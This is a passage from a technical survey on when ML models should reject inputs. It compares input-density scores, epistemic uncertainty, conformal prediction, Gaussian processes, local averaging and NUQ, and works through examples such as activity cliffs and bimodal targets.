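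Deep ensembles do better than the older approximations but can still be overconfident. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compares methods for predicting the effects of turbulence in fluid simulations, with half of the input region left out of training. An exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates in the missing half and a deep ensemble gave the second best, but the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data.

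### More data can hide foreign inputs

Li and colleagues argue that even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty is unsuitable for detecting OOD inputs. They took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to classify planes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for the uncertainty in its weights. Adding training data narrowed the posterior over the weights, but the OOD inputs were as foreign as before. OOD detection therefore got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary last layer with a single set of weights.

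The straight-line example behaves in the same way. With 1,000 training examples instead of ten, the regret at x = 4 falls from 1.46 to about 0.05, even though a sample of 1,000 inputs from N(0, 1) contains on average only 0.03 inputs above 4. The regret falls because every example, wherever it lies, helps to determine the same slope and intercept. If the true relation is linear, the low regret is correct because the prediction at 4 is close to the best possible one. However, the low regret does not indicate that 4 is an unusual input.

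The same distinction applies to new classes. If the classifier of planes, dogs and trucks receives a picture of a cat, the ideal weights would do no better than the learned ones, so the regret is zero even though an error is certain. Li and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty fails as an OOD detector, but not that it fails as an estimate of regret. A rejector that has to detect inputs from new classes needs a different score.

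The regret estimate assumes that the model still describes the relation at unfamiliar inputs. If the line bends at x = 3, the learned prediction at x = 4 may be far from the best one while the computed regret is still 0.05. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited in-distribution data, but this depends on the model. It holds for a last layer whose weights apply to all inputs, whereas in Young's example with two inputs, no amount of data at input 0 reduced the uncertainty at input 1.

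Used as an OOD detector, total uncertainty also flags ambiguous in-distribution inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes networks' predictions uncertain. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated such photographs from the out-of-distribution ones in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Rejecting an ambiguous photograph may still be right if the goal is to avoid errors.

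Conversely, uncertainty scores can be low for inputs from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a data set in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution examples, uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of examples from another data set, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and labels, so the model may have been right to answer many of them. The scores also missed more than 92% of examples from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer, and this is better evidence of a failure.

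### What held-out data can certify

Any of these estimates can be wrong, so practitioners calibrate them on held-out data, for example with conformal prediction. Its simplest form for regression takes the 95% quantile, q, of the absolute residuals on held-out examples and outputs the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. With a small correction to the quantile, this interval is guaranteed to contain the target at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is. The guarantee requires the new and held-out examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, so it does not extend to inputs from another distribution.

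In the literature on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of intervals that contain the target. "Hit rate" is clearer here, because "coverage" also means the share of inputs that a model accepts.

The guaranteed hit rate is an average over all inputs. Suppose 2% of inputs fall in a sparse region where the intervals never contain the target. If the hit rate elsewhere is 97%, the average is 0.98 × 0.97, or just over 95%, so a 95% guarantee still holds. Of 1,000 held-out examples, about 20 come from the sparse region, and all 20 can be misses as long as no more than about 30 of the other 980 are.

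Checking the sparse region separately would reveal this failure, but the region has only 20 held-out examples. A region with 0.1% of inputs would have about one. Held-out data come from the same distribution as training data, so they are scarcest in the same places.

The basic interval also cannot be used for rejection. Its width is the same everywhere, so a threshold on the width would accept either every input or none. For a conformal method to support rejection, its intervals have to be wider where the prediction is less reliable.

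Classification uses sets of labels instead of intervals. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe, a conformal classifier with two classes can output a set with one label, both labels or none. They accept only the sets with one label. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the error rate among accepted predictions is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

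where ε is the overall error rate. If ε is 5%, 1% of sets are empty and 79% have one label, this is 0.04/0.79, or about 5.1%. This is also an average over all accepted inputs.

In binary classification, a prediction set with both labels can be read as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection, but this reading depends on the score used to build the sets. Suppose the method includes every label with a probability of at least 0.7, as can happen when the classifier is accurate. An input with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 then gets an empty set, though it may be ambiguous and close to the training data. If a ReLU network gives one label a probability of 0.99 for an input far from the training data, the set contains only that label and the model accepts the input.

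Recent conformal methods for regression are designed to widen intervals where data are sparse. Cabezas and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, simulated data with 85% of the inputs in two dense regions, from 0 to 1.5 and from 8 to 10, and the rest in a noisy stretch between them. Two established methods that adapt to noise widened the intervals in the noisy stretch as a whole, but not enough near its edges, from 1.5 to 2 and from 7 to 8. The new method, EPICSCORE, widened the intervals there too and kept them suited to the noise where data were plentiful.

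*CREDO* (2026) takes a range of plausible predictions from a Bayesian model, trims the extremes according to the distances to the nearest training inputs, and calibrates the resulting interval. It trims less where those inputs are farther away, so the interval stays wider in sparse regions. This corrects the tendency of common Bayesian intervals to be too narrow where data are scarce. However, the conformal guarantee still holds only on average, so whether the extra width in a sparse region is enough depends on the Bayesian model and the trimming rule.

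## How density and prediction error are related mathematically

How well input density indicates prediction error depends on how the predictor uses its training data. For squared error, averaged over possible training sets, the expected error at an input x has three parts:

expected error = noise variance + variance of the estimate + bias²

The noise variance is the spread of the target at x. The variance of the estimate measures how much the prediction would change with a new training set. The bias is the difference between the average prediction across training sets and the target's true mean at x. The variance of the estimate and the squared bias add up to the regret. The noise does not depend on how many examples lie near x, so density can indicate error only through the estimate's variance and bias, whose formulas depend on the predictor.

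### Linear regression

Suppose the target is a linear function of the input plus noise with constant variance σ², and least squares fits that function to n examples. The fitted function can be written around the mean training input x̄:

f̂(x) = ȳ + β̂ᵀ(x − x̄)

Here ȳ is the average target and β̂ contains the estimated slopes. The average of n targets has variance σ²/n. The slopes have covariance matrix σ²S⁻¹/(n − 1), where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The errors in ȳ and β̂ are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up:

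Var f̂(x) = σ² · (1/n + D²/(n − 1)), with D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

D is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean training input, the same kind of distance that the Mahalanobis score measures in network features. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the leverage of x, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states the identity for the training inputs. With n = 101, the leverage is about 0.01 at the mean and about 0.10 at D = 3 (1/101 + 9/100).

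Since σ² and n are the same for every input, the variance ranks inputs exactly as D does. The density of a single Gaussian fitted to the training inputs falls as D grows, so it gives the same ranking in reverse. The total expected error also ranks inputs as D does, because the noise is constant and the fit is unbiased. In this case, a rejector can use distance, density or uncertainty with the same result. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) uses leverage to detect extrapolation and interprets it both as a distance and as a scaled variance. If an input's leverage exceeds the largest value among the training inputs, the input lies outside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

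The shared ranking does not show how much rejecting an input helps. At D = 3 the expected squared error is 1.10σ², compared with 1.01σ² at the mean, so a tenfold rise in the variance of the fit adds only 9% to the expected error. If rejecting has a loss of 2σ², Chow's rule rejects an input only when D exceeds about 10. A density threshold that rejects the 5% of inputs with the lowest density would withhold many predictions that are nearly as accurate as the rest.

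Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, make leverage easier to interpret by taking its reciprocal. This effective sample size is the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be as precise as the prediction. In the example with n = 101, it is 101 at the mean and 10 at D = 3. The paper applies it to data on 1,214 heart-attack patients, 28 of whom were in shock on arrival. In a linear regression on age and shock, the effective sample size for those 28 ranged from 25.2 to 28.0, although the model was fitted to all 1,214 patients.

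Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, not local density. An exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that if a training input occurs s times, its leverage is at most 1/s. Many training points at an input therefore guarantee a low variance there, but the variance can also be low where there are no data. In the earlier example with five training points at −1 and five at 1, the leverage is lower in the empty gap at 0 than at either cluster, whereas a rejection rule based on a kernel density estimate with a small bandwidth would reject 0 before either cluster. If the relation bends in the gap, the prediction there has a bias that the leverage does not include.

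In logistic regression, the effective sample size does not always fall with distance from the training data, even though the logit is a linear function of the input. If the logit has variance v and the predicted probability is p, the effective sample size is approximately 1/(v · p(1 − p)). Suppose p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and v = 0.05 + 0.07x², which is roughly what 100 training inputs from N(0, 1) would give. The effective sample size is then 80 at x = 0 and falls to 29 at x = 2, but rises to about 3,100 at x = 10 because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than v grows.

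Thomassen and colleagues saw this in the heart-attack data. The youngest patients had larger effective sample sizes than patients of average age, and some values exceeded 1,214. They point out that this makes sense if the risk really keeps approaching zero, as the model assumes. If it does not, the model is overconfident for the same reason as a ReLU network far from its training data.

### Gaussian processes

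Gaussian process regression does not assume a straight line. It starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, usually lower the further apart they are. After observing the targets y at the training inputs, the prediction at x has

mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

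The matrix K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, the vector k(x) contains those between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The targets y affect the mean but not the variance, so once the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, one can compute the variance at every input before measuring any targets.

The reason is that when two variables are jointly Gaussian, learning the value of one shifts the mean of the other by an amount that depends on that value, but the variance that remains does not depend on it. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the remaining variance is always 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Likewise, the regret of the Bayesian straight line that Franc and Paplham use as an example depends on the training inputs, the noise variances and the prior, but not on the observed targets.

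With a typical kernel and fixed constants, the variance of a Gaussian process is therefore a kind of distance score. It is low near training inputs and rises towards k(x, x) far from them, including in wide gaps between clusters. It does not depend on the training targets, so it does not show whether the function is calm or erratic. Suppose there are ten training inputs at 1, 2, …, 10, no noise, and a kernel a · exp(−|x − x′|) with amplitude a = 1. The kernel value is 0.61 between a midpoint and either neighbouring input, and 0.37 between the two neighbours. The variance at the midpoint is then 1 − 2 · 0.61²/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.46, for any targets.

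Practitioners usually fit the hyperparameters, the constants in the kernel, by maximising the probability of the observed targets. If a is the only one, its best value is yᵀC⁻¹y/n, where C is the matrix K for a = 1. The table shows the effect for three sets of targets at the same ten inputs:

| Targets | Variance at midpoints, a = 1 | Fitted a | Variance at midpoints, fitted a |
|---|---|---|---|
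| Nearly flat (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …) | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Oscillating (1, −1, 1, …) | 0.46 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| Nearly flat up to 5, oscillating from 6 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Fitting the amplitude gives the flat data and the oscillating data different variances when each is fitted alone, because the targets now influence the variance. But the amplitude is a single number for the whole input space. In the mixed data set, the variance is 0.46 at both 2.5 and 7.5, which is about 50 times the variance from the flat data alone and half the variance from the oscillating data alone. A rejector would treat the two inputs alike, although the function varies ten times as much around 7.5. Fitting the length scale, which sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance, has the same limitation. A kernel whose constants vary across the input space can avoid it, but needs enough data in each region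 to estimate them.

### Local averaging

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts a weighted average of the targets near x:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = K((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σⱼ K((x − xⱼ)/h)

Here K is a bump function and h a bandwidth, as in kernel density estimation. In d dimensions, roughly n · h^d · p(x) training inputs lie close enough to count. An average of m independent targets with noise variance σ²(x) has variance σ²(x)/m, which gives

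Var f̂(x) ≈ C · σ²(x) / (n · h^d · p(x))

where C depends only on the shape of K. If the noise is the same everywhere, the variance is inversely proportional to the density, and the two rankings agree. If the noise varies, the ranking depends on the ratio σ²(x)/p(x).

Consider two inputs in one dimension, with n = 1,000 and h = 0.1. Let K give equal weight to all examples in a window of width h, so that C = 1, and ignore the bias:

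| Density | Noise variance | Ratio | Examples in window | Variance of estimate | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The denser input has 20 times as many examples in its window, but its estimate has twice the variance. A density threshold would reject the sparser input first, which is the wrong order for limiting either total error or regret.

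The bias depends on the shape of the true function. In one dimension, with a symmetric K, it is approximately

bias ≈ c · h² · (½ f″(x) + f′(x) · p′(x)/p(x))

where c is another constant of the kernel. The curvature f″ matters because an average over both sides of a peak is lower than the peak. The slope f′ matters where the density is uneven. If the function rises to the right and most neighbours lie on the right, the average is too high. A given change in density has more effect where p(x) is small, so the bias also tends to be larger in sparse regions. But where the density is locally flat, its level drops out of the formula, and a sharp peak causes the same bias at a density of 0.4 as at 0.02. More data reduces this bias only if the bandwidth shrinks.

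At the edge of the training data the bias is larger, of order h times the slope, because all neighbours lie on one side. Suppose the true function is 2x, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the estimator averages over inputs within a distance of 1. At x = 5 the prediction is 10, which is correct. At x = 10 the estimator averages over inputs from 9 to 10 and predicts 19 instead of 20. At x = 12 it can't make a prediction, because no training inputs are within a distance of 1.

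### Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, turn the variance formula into a rejector for classifiers. Their method, NUQ, applies local averaging to the features of a trained network. With two classes, let η(x) be the probability of class 1. NUQ estimates it by η̂(x), the weighted share of class 1 among the neighbours, and derives its uncertainty score in three steps:

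1. A classifier that knew η would be wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). This is the aleatoric part.
2. Using η̂ instead of η adds at most 2|η̂ − η| to the probability of an error.
3. With many examples, η̂ − η is approximately normal with variance τ² = C · η(1 − η)/(n · h^d · p(x)), where η(1 − η) is the variance of a label that is either 0 or 1. The average size of such an error is √(2/π) · τ, or about 0.8τ.

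Putting the estimates into these formulas gives the total uncertainty:

U(x) = min(η̂, 1 − η̂) + 2√(2/π) · τ̂(x)

The second term is the epistemic part. (A table of kernel constants in the paper implies a different power of h, which changes the weight of this term but not the order in which it ranks inputs.)

With a rejection cost of λ, NUQ accepts an input only if min(η̂, 1 − η̂) + z · τ̂ ≤ λ, where a larger z makes the rule more cautious. For example, with z = 1.645 (95% confidence), λ = 0.2 and C = 1, NUQ accepts an input if 36 of its 40 neighbours belong to class 1, because the left side is 0.1 + 1.645 · 0.047 = 0.18. If 9 of 10 neighbours belong to class 1, the left side is 0.1 + 1.645 · 0.095 = 0.26, so NUQ rejects the input. Applying Chow's threshold to the estimated probability would accept both inputs, because that probability is 0.9 in each case. Kotelevskii and colleagues proved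 that NUQ's expected loss approaches that of Chow's rule at every input with positive density if h shrinks slowly enough for the number of neighbours to keep growing.

If all the neighbours have the same label, the estimated noise η̂(1 − η̂) is zero, which makes the epistemic term zero too, however few or distant the neighbours are. An implementation therefore needs a lower limit on the noise estimate. In a simulation by Kotelevskii and colleagues, NUQ improved on the plain threshold at a sparse input and performed about as well at dense ones. Where the labels had no noise, the plain threshold did better because it quickly learned the right class while NUQ was still too conservative.

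Another gap in the argument is that the formula describes the error of a local average, while the user wants to know the network's error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Kotelevskii and colleagues found that the local average and the network gave the same label to 97.5% of test images, and that most disagreements occurred where uncertainty was high. This supports using the score for ordinary inputs, but it does not show that the score describes the network's error on foreign inputs, where the network extrapolates and a local average does not.

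They also tested the epistemic term as an OOD detector, with these AUROC values:

| Training images | OOD images | Top class probability | Ensemble of five | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.741 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 0.804 | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.995 |

(The paper's discussion swaps the two ImageNet sets. The table must be right, since a result far below chance for the top class probability fits the confidently misclassified images of ImageNet-O.)

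NUQ's gains on ImageNet probably come from its density estimator rather than from the ratio of noise to density. On CIFAR-100, where NUQ used a Gaussian mixture like DDU's to estimate density, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.003 on all three OOD sets. On ImageNet, NUQ used kernel density estimation, and Kotelevskii and colleagues credit its flexibility for the improvement. But the better estimator differed between data sets. On CIFAR-100, kernel density estimation with a Gaussian kernel lowered the AUROC for SVHN from 0.897 to 0.844. Without OOD examples, a user would not know which estimator to choose. The result on ImageNet-R is also weak evidence about errors, because that set contains paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet's own classes, many of which a classifier could label correctly.

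Gains were smaller in tests of rejection itself. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a language model on small fractions of three text-classification data sets and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve. NUQ did about as well as the top class probability at recognising paraphrases. It did as well or better at judging whether sentences were grammatical at every training size, while DDU did much worse than the top class probability with 1% of the data. NUQ was clearly better at classifying the sentiment of film reviews only with very little data, and all methods were close when trained on 1.5% or more of the training set.

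### When the noise estimate is itself uncertain

The example with densities of 0.4 and 0.02 took the noise variances as known. A rejector has to estimate them from the same neighbours, and two targets are too few to establish that the noise variance is 0.1. Denis and colleagues compare the estimated variance with a threshold as if it were exact. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, extend NUQ's approach to regression by lowering the threshold where the variance estimate is less reliable. Their rule accepts an input if

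σ̂²(x) ≤ λ · (1 − z · √(2C / (n · h^d · p̂(x))))

and if the estimated density p̂(x) also exceeds a small minimum. Here λ is again the loss for rejecting. With z = 1.645 and C = 1, an input with 40 neighbours passes if its estimated noise variance is at most 0.63λ. With two neighbours the right side is negative, so the rule rejects the input whatever the noise estimate. The same happens for any input with fewer than about 5.4 neighbours. Low density alone is then enough for rejection, while high density never guarantees acceptance.

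This limit loosens as the data set grows, unlike a quantile threshold on density. With 10,000 examples instead of 1,000 and the same bandwidth, the input with density 0.02 has 20 neighbours and passes if its estimated noise variance is at most 0.48λ.

Noskov and colleagues proved that where the noise is clearly too high to accept, the excess loss falls exponentially as the number of neighbours grows. It falls more slowly where the noise is low enough to accept, because the prediction error remains. Their guarantees cover only inputs that lie in dense enough regions and are not too close to the edge of the data, where the bias would be larger.

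They also tested the rule on the aerofoil measurements, using a training set with few examples at high angles of attack and a test set with many. At the same coverage, setting z above zero gave a lower error than comparing the variance estimate directly with λ. High coverage was impossible, however, because the density requirement always excluded some inputs.

On another data set, about computer activity, Noskov and colleagues compared the 12 original variables with the features of a small network that had 50 units per layer. The rule clearly beat the direct comparison in the network's features, but z lost its statistical meaning there. Density estimates varied so widely in the larger space that the confidence levels used for the original variables gave about the same results as z = 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers had to vary z directly to see any effect of caution. In a feature space of that size,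 a user therefore has to tune z on data rather than derive it from a chosen confidence level.

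## Output variation that input density does not show

An input density score does not use the targets, so shuffling the training targets would not change it, even though no model could then predict the target from the input. A density score computed on a network's features depends on the targets indirectly, because they shaped the features during training. Once the network is fixed, however, this score is also the same whether the targets near an input are similar or vary widely.

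### Noise in a well-sampled region

People who guess a stranger's age from a photograph give different answers, and collecting more photographs would not make them agree. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of a network's error comes from such disagreement. They used image collections with several people's labels for each picture and treated the spread of the labels as the true p(y|x). They then split the expected loss into regret, which a better model could avoid, and noise, which it could not. For the age guesses, about 65% of the expected loss was noise. On eight other collections, the share ranged from 38% to 95% for networks trained on all the labels of each image. Networks trained on only one label per image had more regret, so the share of noise was lower, between 29% and 56%.

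Error from noise in the outputs does not depend on how many training examples lie near an input, so it cannot be estimated from density. A rejector that has to limit the total error needs a separate estimate of the noise, however large the training set is.

### Activity cliffs

A target can also change sharply between neighbouring inputs without any noise. Suppose a predictor returns the target of the nearest training example, at distance r, and the true target changes by at most L per unit of distance. The error is then at most L · r. With r = 0.1, this limit is 0.1 if L = 1 and 5 if L = 50. A distance score provides r, but L depends on the target and cannot be determined from the inputs alone.

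Chemists often meet this problem when they predict how strongly a compound acts on a protein. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) defines an activity cliff as a pair of compounds that differ by a small structural change but bind to the same protein with very different strength. The usual threshold is a tenfold or hundredfold difference in activity, according to *Benchmarking compound activity prediction for real-world drug discovery applications*. Cliffs are common, and *Network-based piecewise linear regression for QSAR modelling* reports that in five data sets, 21% to 26% of compounds differed unexpectedly in activity from most of their structural neighbours.

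Some of these differences may be measurement errors. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024), a thesis, notes that chemists sometimes dismiss cliffs for this reason, but warns that removing them from the training data can discard a lot of pharmacological information. One of its examples is a pair of compounds tested in the same assay against factor Xa, a blood-clotting protein.

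Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, extend the idea to other molecular properties and give measured values. One of their data sets records the lipophilicity of 4,200 molecules as logD, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between a compound's concentrations in an oily solvent and in water. They selected 1,686 pairs of molecules with very similar structures but very different logD values. In the most extreme quarter of these pairs, the average similarity was 0.78, meaning that the two molecules shared about 78% of the structural fragments present in either one. Their logD differed by 2.07 on average, a factor of about 117 in the concentration ratio.

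Hu and colleagues then divided the molecules into training and test sets so that no cliff pair lay entirely in the test set. They trained five neural networks and grouped the test molecules by the steepness of their cliffs. All five networks made errors 1.4 to 1.8 times as large in the steepest group as in the mildest. A distance-based rejector would have used similarity to the nearest training molecule, but this similarity was almost useless for ranking the errors. The rank correlation between similarity and error was between −0.009 and −0.105, where −1 would be ideal.

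Cliff steepness is not a usable score either, because calculating it requires the test molecule's measured value. Grouping molecules by steepness also makes larger errors likely in the steepest group, because a molecule whose value differs greatly from its neighbours' values is hard to predict for any model that learns from them. Even so, the rank correlation between steepness and error was only 0.11 to 0.19, so cliffs explain a modest part of the error on these data.

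Hu and colleagues report similar error increases for three quantum-chemical properties of about 134,000 small molecules, but that result is weaker evidence about cliffs. The values were calculated rather than measured, and the average similarity within the selected pairs was only 0.04 to 0.11, so most of the paired molecules were not close neighbours.

Part of the error at cliffs is avoidable, so measurement noise cannot account for all of it. When Hu and colleagues gave more weight to training molecules near cliffs, one network's average error on the lipophilicity data fell by 9.7%.

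### Two outcomes for one input

When the input omits a variable that affects the outcome, the same input can have two likely outcomes. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to reach a goal with an obstacle near the straight path. The input records the starting positions and velocities of everything in the scene. The target is the agent's largest sideways deviation from the straight path, negative to the left and positive to the right. The agent sometimes moves at random, and an early random move can determine which side of the obstacle it passes. Repeated runs from the same start therefore fall into two groups, and their average corresponds to a path close to the obstacle, which the agent rarely takes.

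The random moves are a missing variable, because the outcome depends on them but the input does not record them. If z is such a variable, the density of the recorded input is

p(x) = Σ_z p(x, z)

This sum combines cases that have different outcomes but look identical to the model. Running the simulation a thousand times from the same starting point makes that point very common in the training data, but both outcomes remain equally likely.

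The problem is worse if the missing variable never varied during training. Suppose a van uses 10 litres of fuel on a route when empty and 15 when loaded, and nobody records the load. If the van was loaded on half of the training trips, the targets include both values, so a model can learn that fuel use varies. If it was always empty, every target is 10 litres. On the first loaded trip, the recorded input is the same as before and the prediction is 5 litres too low. No score that uses only the recorded input and the training data can detect this error.

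### A model that is too simple

Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The least-squares line is flat, at y = 1/3. It is correct at about x = ±0.58, too high by 1/3 at x = 0 and too low by 2/3 at x = ±1. The input density is the same across this range, so it cannot rank these inputs by error.

### Rejecting correct predictions

A density-based rejector can also withhold correct predictions. Suppose two classes are equally common, with inputs that follow N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). The best classifier chooses the class by the sign of the input and is wrong 15.9% of the time. The 5% of inputs with the lowest density lie more than about 2.65 from zero, far from the boundary between the classes, so the classifier is almost always right about them. Rejecting them raises the selective risk to 16.7%, whereas rejecting the 5% closest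 to zero, where the density is highest, lowers it to 14.2%.

In regression, density-based rejection is needless where the target hardly changes or follows a simple rule that the model has learned. If the target changes by at most 0.01 per unit of distance, a nearest neighbour 5 units away predicts it to within 0.05. A density threshold would also withhold the straight line's prediction at x = 4, although the line's regret there was low after 1,000 examples.

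The argument for rejecting low-density inputs is that sparse data cannot confirm that the simple rule still holds for them. In the example with two classes, the classifier is right in the tails because both distributions are exactly normal. A third class beyond x = 4 would make its predictions there wrong, and the training data would contain no sign of it. Rejecting rare inputs therefore makes sense if errors would be very harmful and nothing else supports the rule. An engineer who knows that a spring's extension is proportional to the load up to a certain limit has such support and can accept a prediction for a rare load below that limit.

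### Three regions on one line

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem that separates fast change, sparse data and noise. They chose the true function, the noise and the training density themselves, so they could compute the best possible score for each task exactly. The inputs run from 0.01 to 1, and the example has three regions:

- **Region A**, at the left end, has a fast-changing target and little noise. The true function closely follows a sine wave whose frequency falls from left to right. It completes almost five oscillations between 0.01 and 0.1, and fewer than two over the rest of the range.
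- **Region B**, around 0.4, has few training data. The training density is otherwise proportional to x, but here Paplhám and colleagues lowered it to 2% of that value.
- **Region C**, at the right end, has heavy noise and a slowly changing target. The noise variance is 4x⁴ + 0.001, or about 2.6 at x = 0.9, compared with 0.0014 at x = 0.1.

The training density is nine times as high at 0.9 as at 0.1, so the noisiest region is also the best sampled.

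The predictor is a Bayesian regression on bump-shaped functions, fitted once to 50 training examples. It knows the noise variance, and its model class contains the true function. New inputs are spread evenly over the range, and each score selects 20% of them:

| Task | Score | Inputs with the highest 20% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total error | Noise variance plus regret | Noisy region C |
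| Minimise regret | Squared distance from the prediction to the true mean | Where the prediction is wrong |
| Detect OOD inputs | Uniform density divided by training density | Where training data are sparse |
| Choose a label for information | Expected information about the model's parameters | Where a label would reveal most about the parameters |
| Choose a label to reduce error | Expected fall in error over the whole range | Where a label would improve the model most |

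Paplhám and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of inputs in both, divided by the number in either. The overlap between the selections based on total error and density was at most 0.01. Each selection contained 20% of inputs, so at least 98% of the inputs that density rejected were outside the 20% with the highest expected error. Density was better at finding inputs with high regret, but the overlap was at most 0.35, so no more than about half of the inputs it rejected were among the 20% with the highest regret. Some of that overlap may come from region A, because the training density also falls towards the left end. If the fast oscillations were in a well-sampled part of the range, density would not help find them.

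The overlap between total error and regret was 0.26, so the two selections share about two fifths of their inputs. They probably overlap because noisy targets also make the true function harder to estimate, so the prediction in region C has some avoidable error on top of the noise.

The example from Paplhám and colleagues shows that the rules can select different inputs even when every quantity is known exactly, so a better density estimate would not make them agree. They designed the example to make the tasks differ, so it does not show how often they differ in practice. The model class contains the true function, so the example also leaves out models that are too simple to represent it.

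### Where the noise estimate comes from

An uncertainty model can also miss region C if it assumes that the noise variance is the same everywhere, as a basic Gaussian process does. Ignoring the gap at region B, the noise variance averages about 1.3 over the training inputs, so the model would use that value throughout. This is half the true noise variance at x = 0.9 and almost a thousand times the true value at x = 0.1. Only the variance of the fit would then differ between inputs, and it tends to be lowest where training data are densest. A rejector based on this model would therefore tend to accept region C first, as a density-based one does.

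Estimating the noise from the residuals near each input corrects this. It can also reveal that a model is too simple. In the example of the straight line and the parabola, the squared residual is 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.44 at x = ±1. A flexible second regression that learns these values ranks the inputs correctly by error, but attributes all of the error to noise, although the data contain none. This does not harm a rule that limits total error. However, a rule that rejects by regret would accept these inputs because their error appears irreducible, even though a parabola would predict them perfectly.

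### Errors that ensemble members share

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal an error that all its members make. If ten members each fit a straight line to their own 1,000 examples of the parabola, their predictions at x = 0 average about 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The true value is 0, so the shared error is about 35 times as large as the disagreement.

Neural networks can share an error even when they are flexible enough to represent the true function. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman tested a deep ensemble on the oscillating function that later inspired the example with three regions. Each member predicted a mean and a noise variance. At the left end, where the true noise is close to zero, the members failed to follow the fast oscillations. Their predictions were similar, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, while the estimated noise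 was too high. The same problems appeared on a real regression data set.

The noise estimate was too high because the networks learned it from squared residuals, which include the squared bias as well as the noise. *Position* attributes this bias to limited training data and to regularisation, the restrictions on a model that prevent it from fitting noise. Every member has the same restrictions, so averaging more members does not remove the error.

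*Position* recommends treating epistemic uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, on held-out data or with domain experts. It notes that distance-based scores also leave out systematic error. A second model trained to predict the first model's loss is more robust because the loss includes every kind of error, but the second model has to be trained and maintained separately.

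### Learning where cliffs are likely

Residuals help with activity cliffs only if the training data contain sharp changes nearby. Suppose ten similar molecules all have a logD near 1, and a new molecule similar to them has a logD of 3. The known molecules are close together and easy to predict, so the rejector would accept the prediction for the new one whether it used the density score or the residuals. If the known molecules differed widely in logD, the residuals would be large and the rejector could use them as a warning.

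Some evidence suggests that models can learn where cliffs are likely. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) describes a model that ranks the positions on a molecule by how likely a small change there is to have a disproportionately large effect. The top-ranked position was correct 53% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. The paper concludes that predicting where cliffs occur is feasible, but predicting which specific change to make is not. Identifying the sensitive positions may be enough for a rejector, which only has to withhold a prediction, not correct it. At 53% accuracy, however, relying on the top-ranked position would still leave many cliffs undetected.

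### Measuring uncertainty when a target has several likely values

When a target has two likely values, the right measure of uncertainty depends on what the model predicts. Variance is the right measure if the model predicts the mean under squared error, as in Chow's rule, but it can be misleading if the model predicts the mode, the most likely value.

Goring and colleagues propose a measure called QUEST for models that predict the mode. It uses the highest density region, the smallest set of target values that contains a given share of the probability. Local QUEST is the total length of this region for one chosen share, and global QUEST is the average length over all shares. The region may consist of separate intervals, and the gaps between them do not count towards the length.

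One of their simulated data sets shows the difference. At each input x, the target follows one of two normal distributions with equal probability. Both have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their centres lie 0.5 + |x| above and below a midpoint. Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 pushes the two peaks further apart without making either one wider:

| Input | Variance | Length of the region with 68% of the probability |
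|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.29 | about 0.8 |
| x = 2 | 6.29 | about 0.8 |

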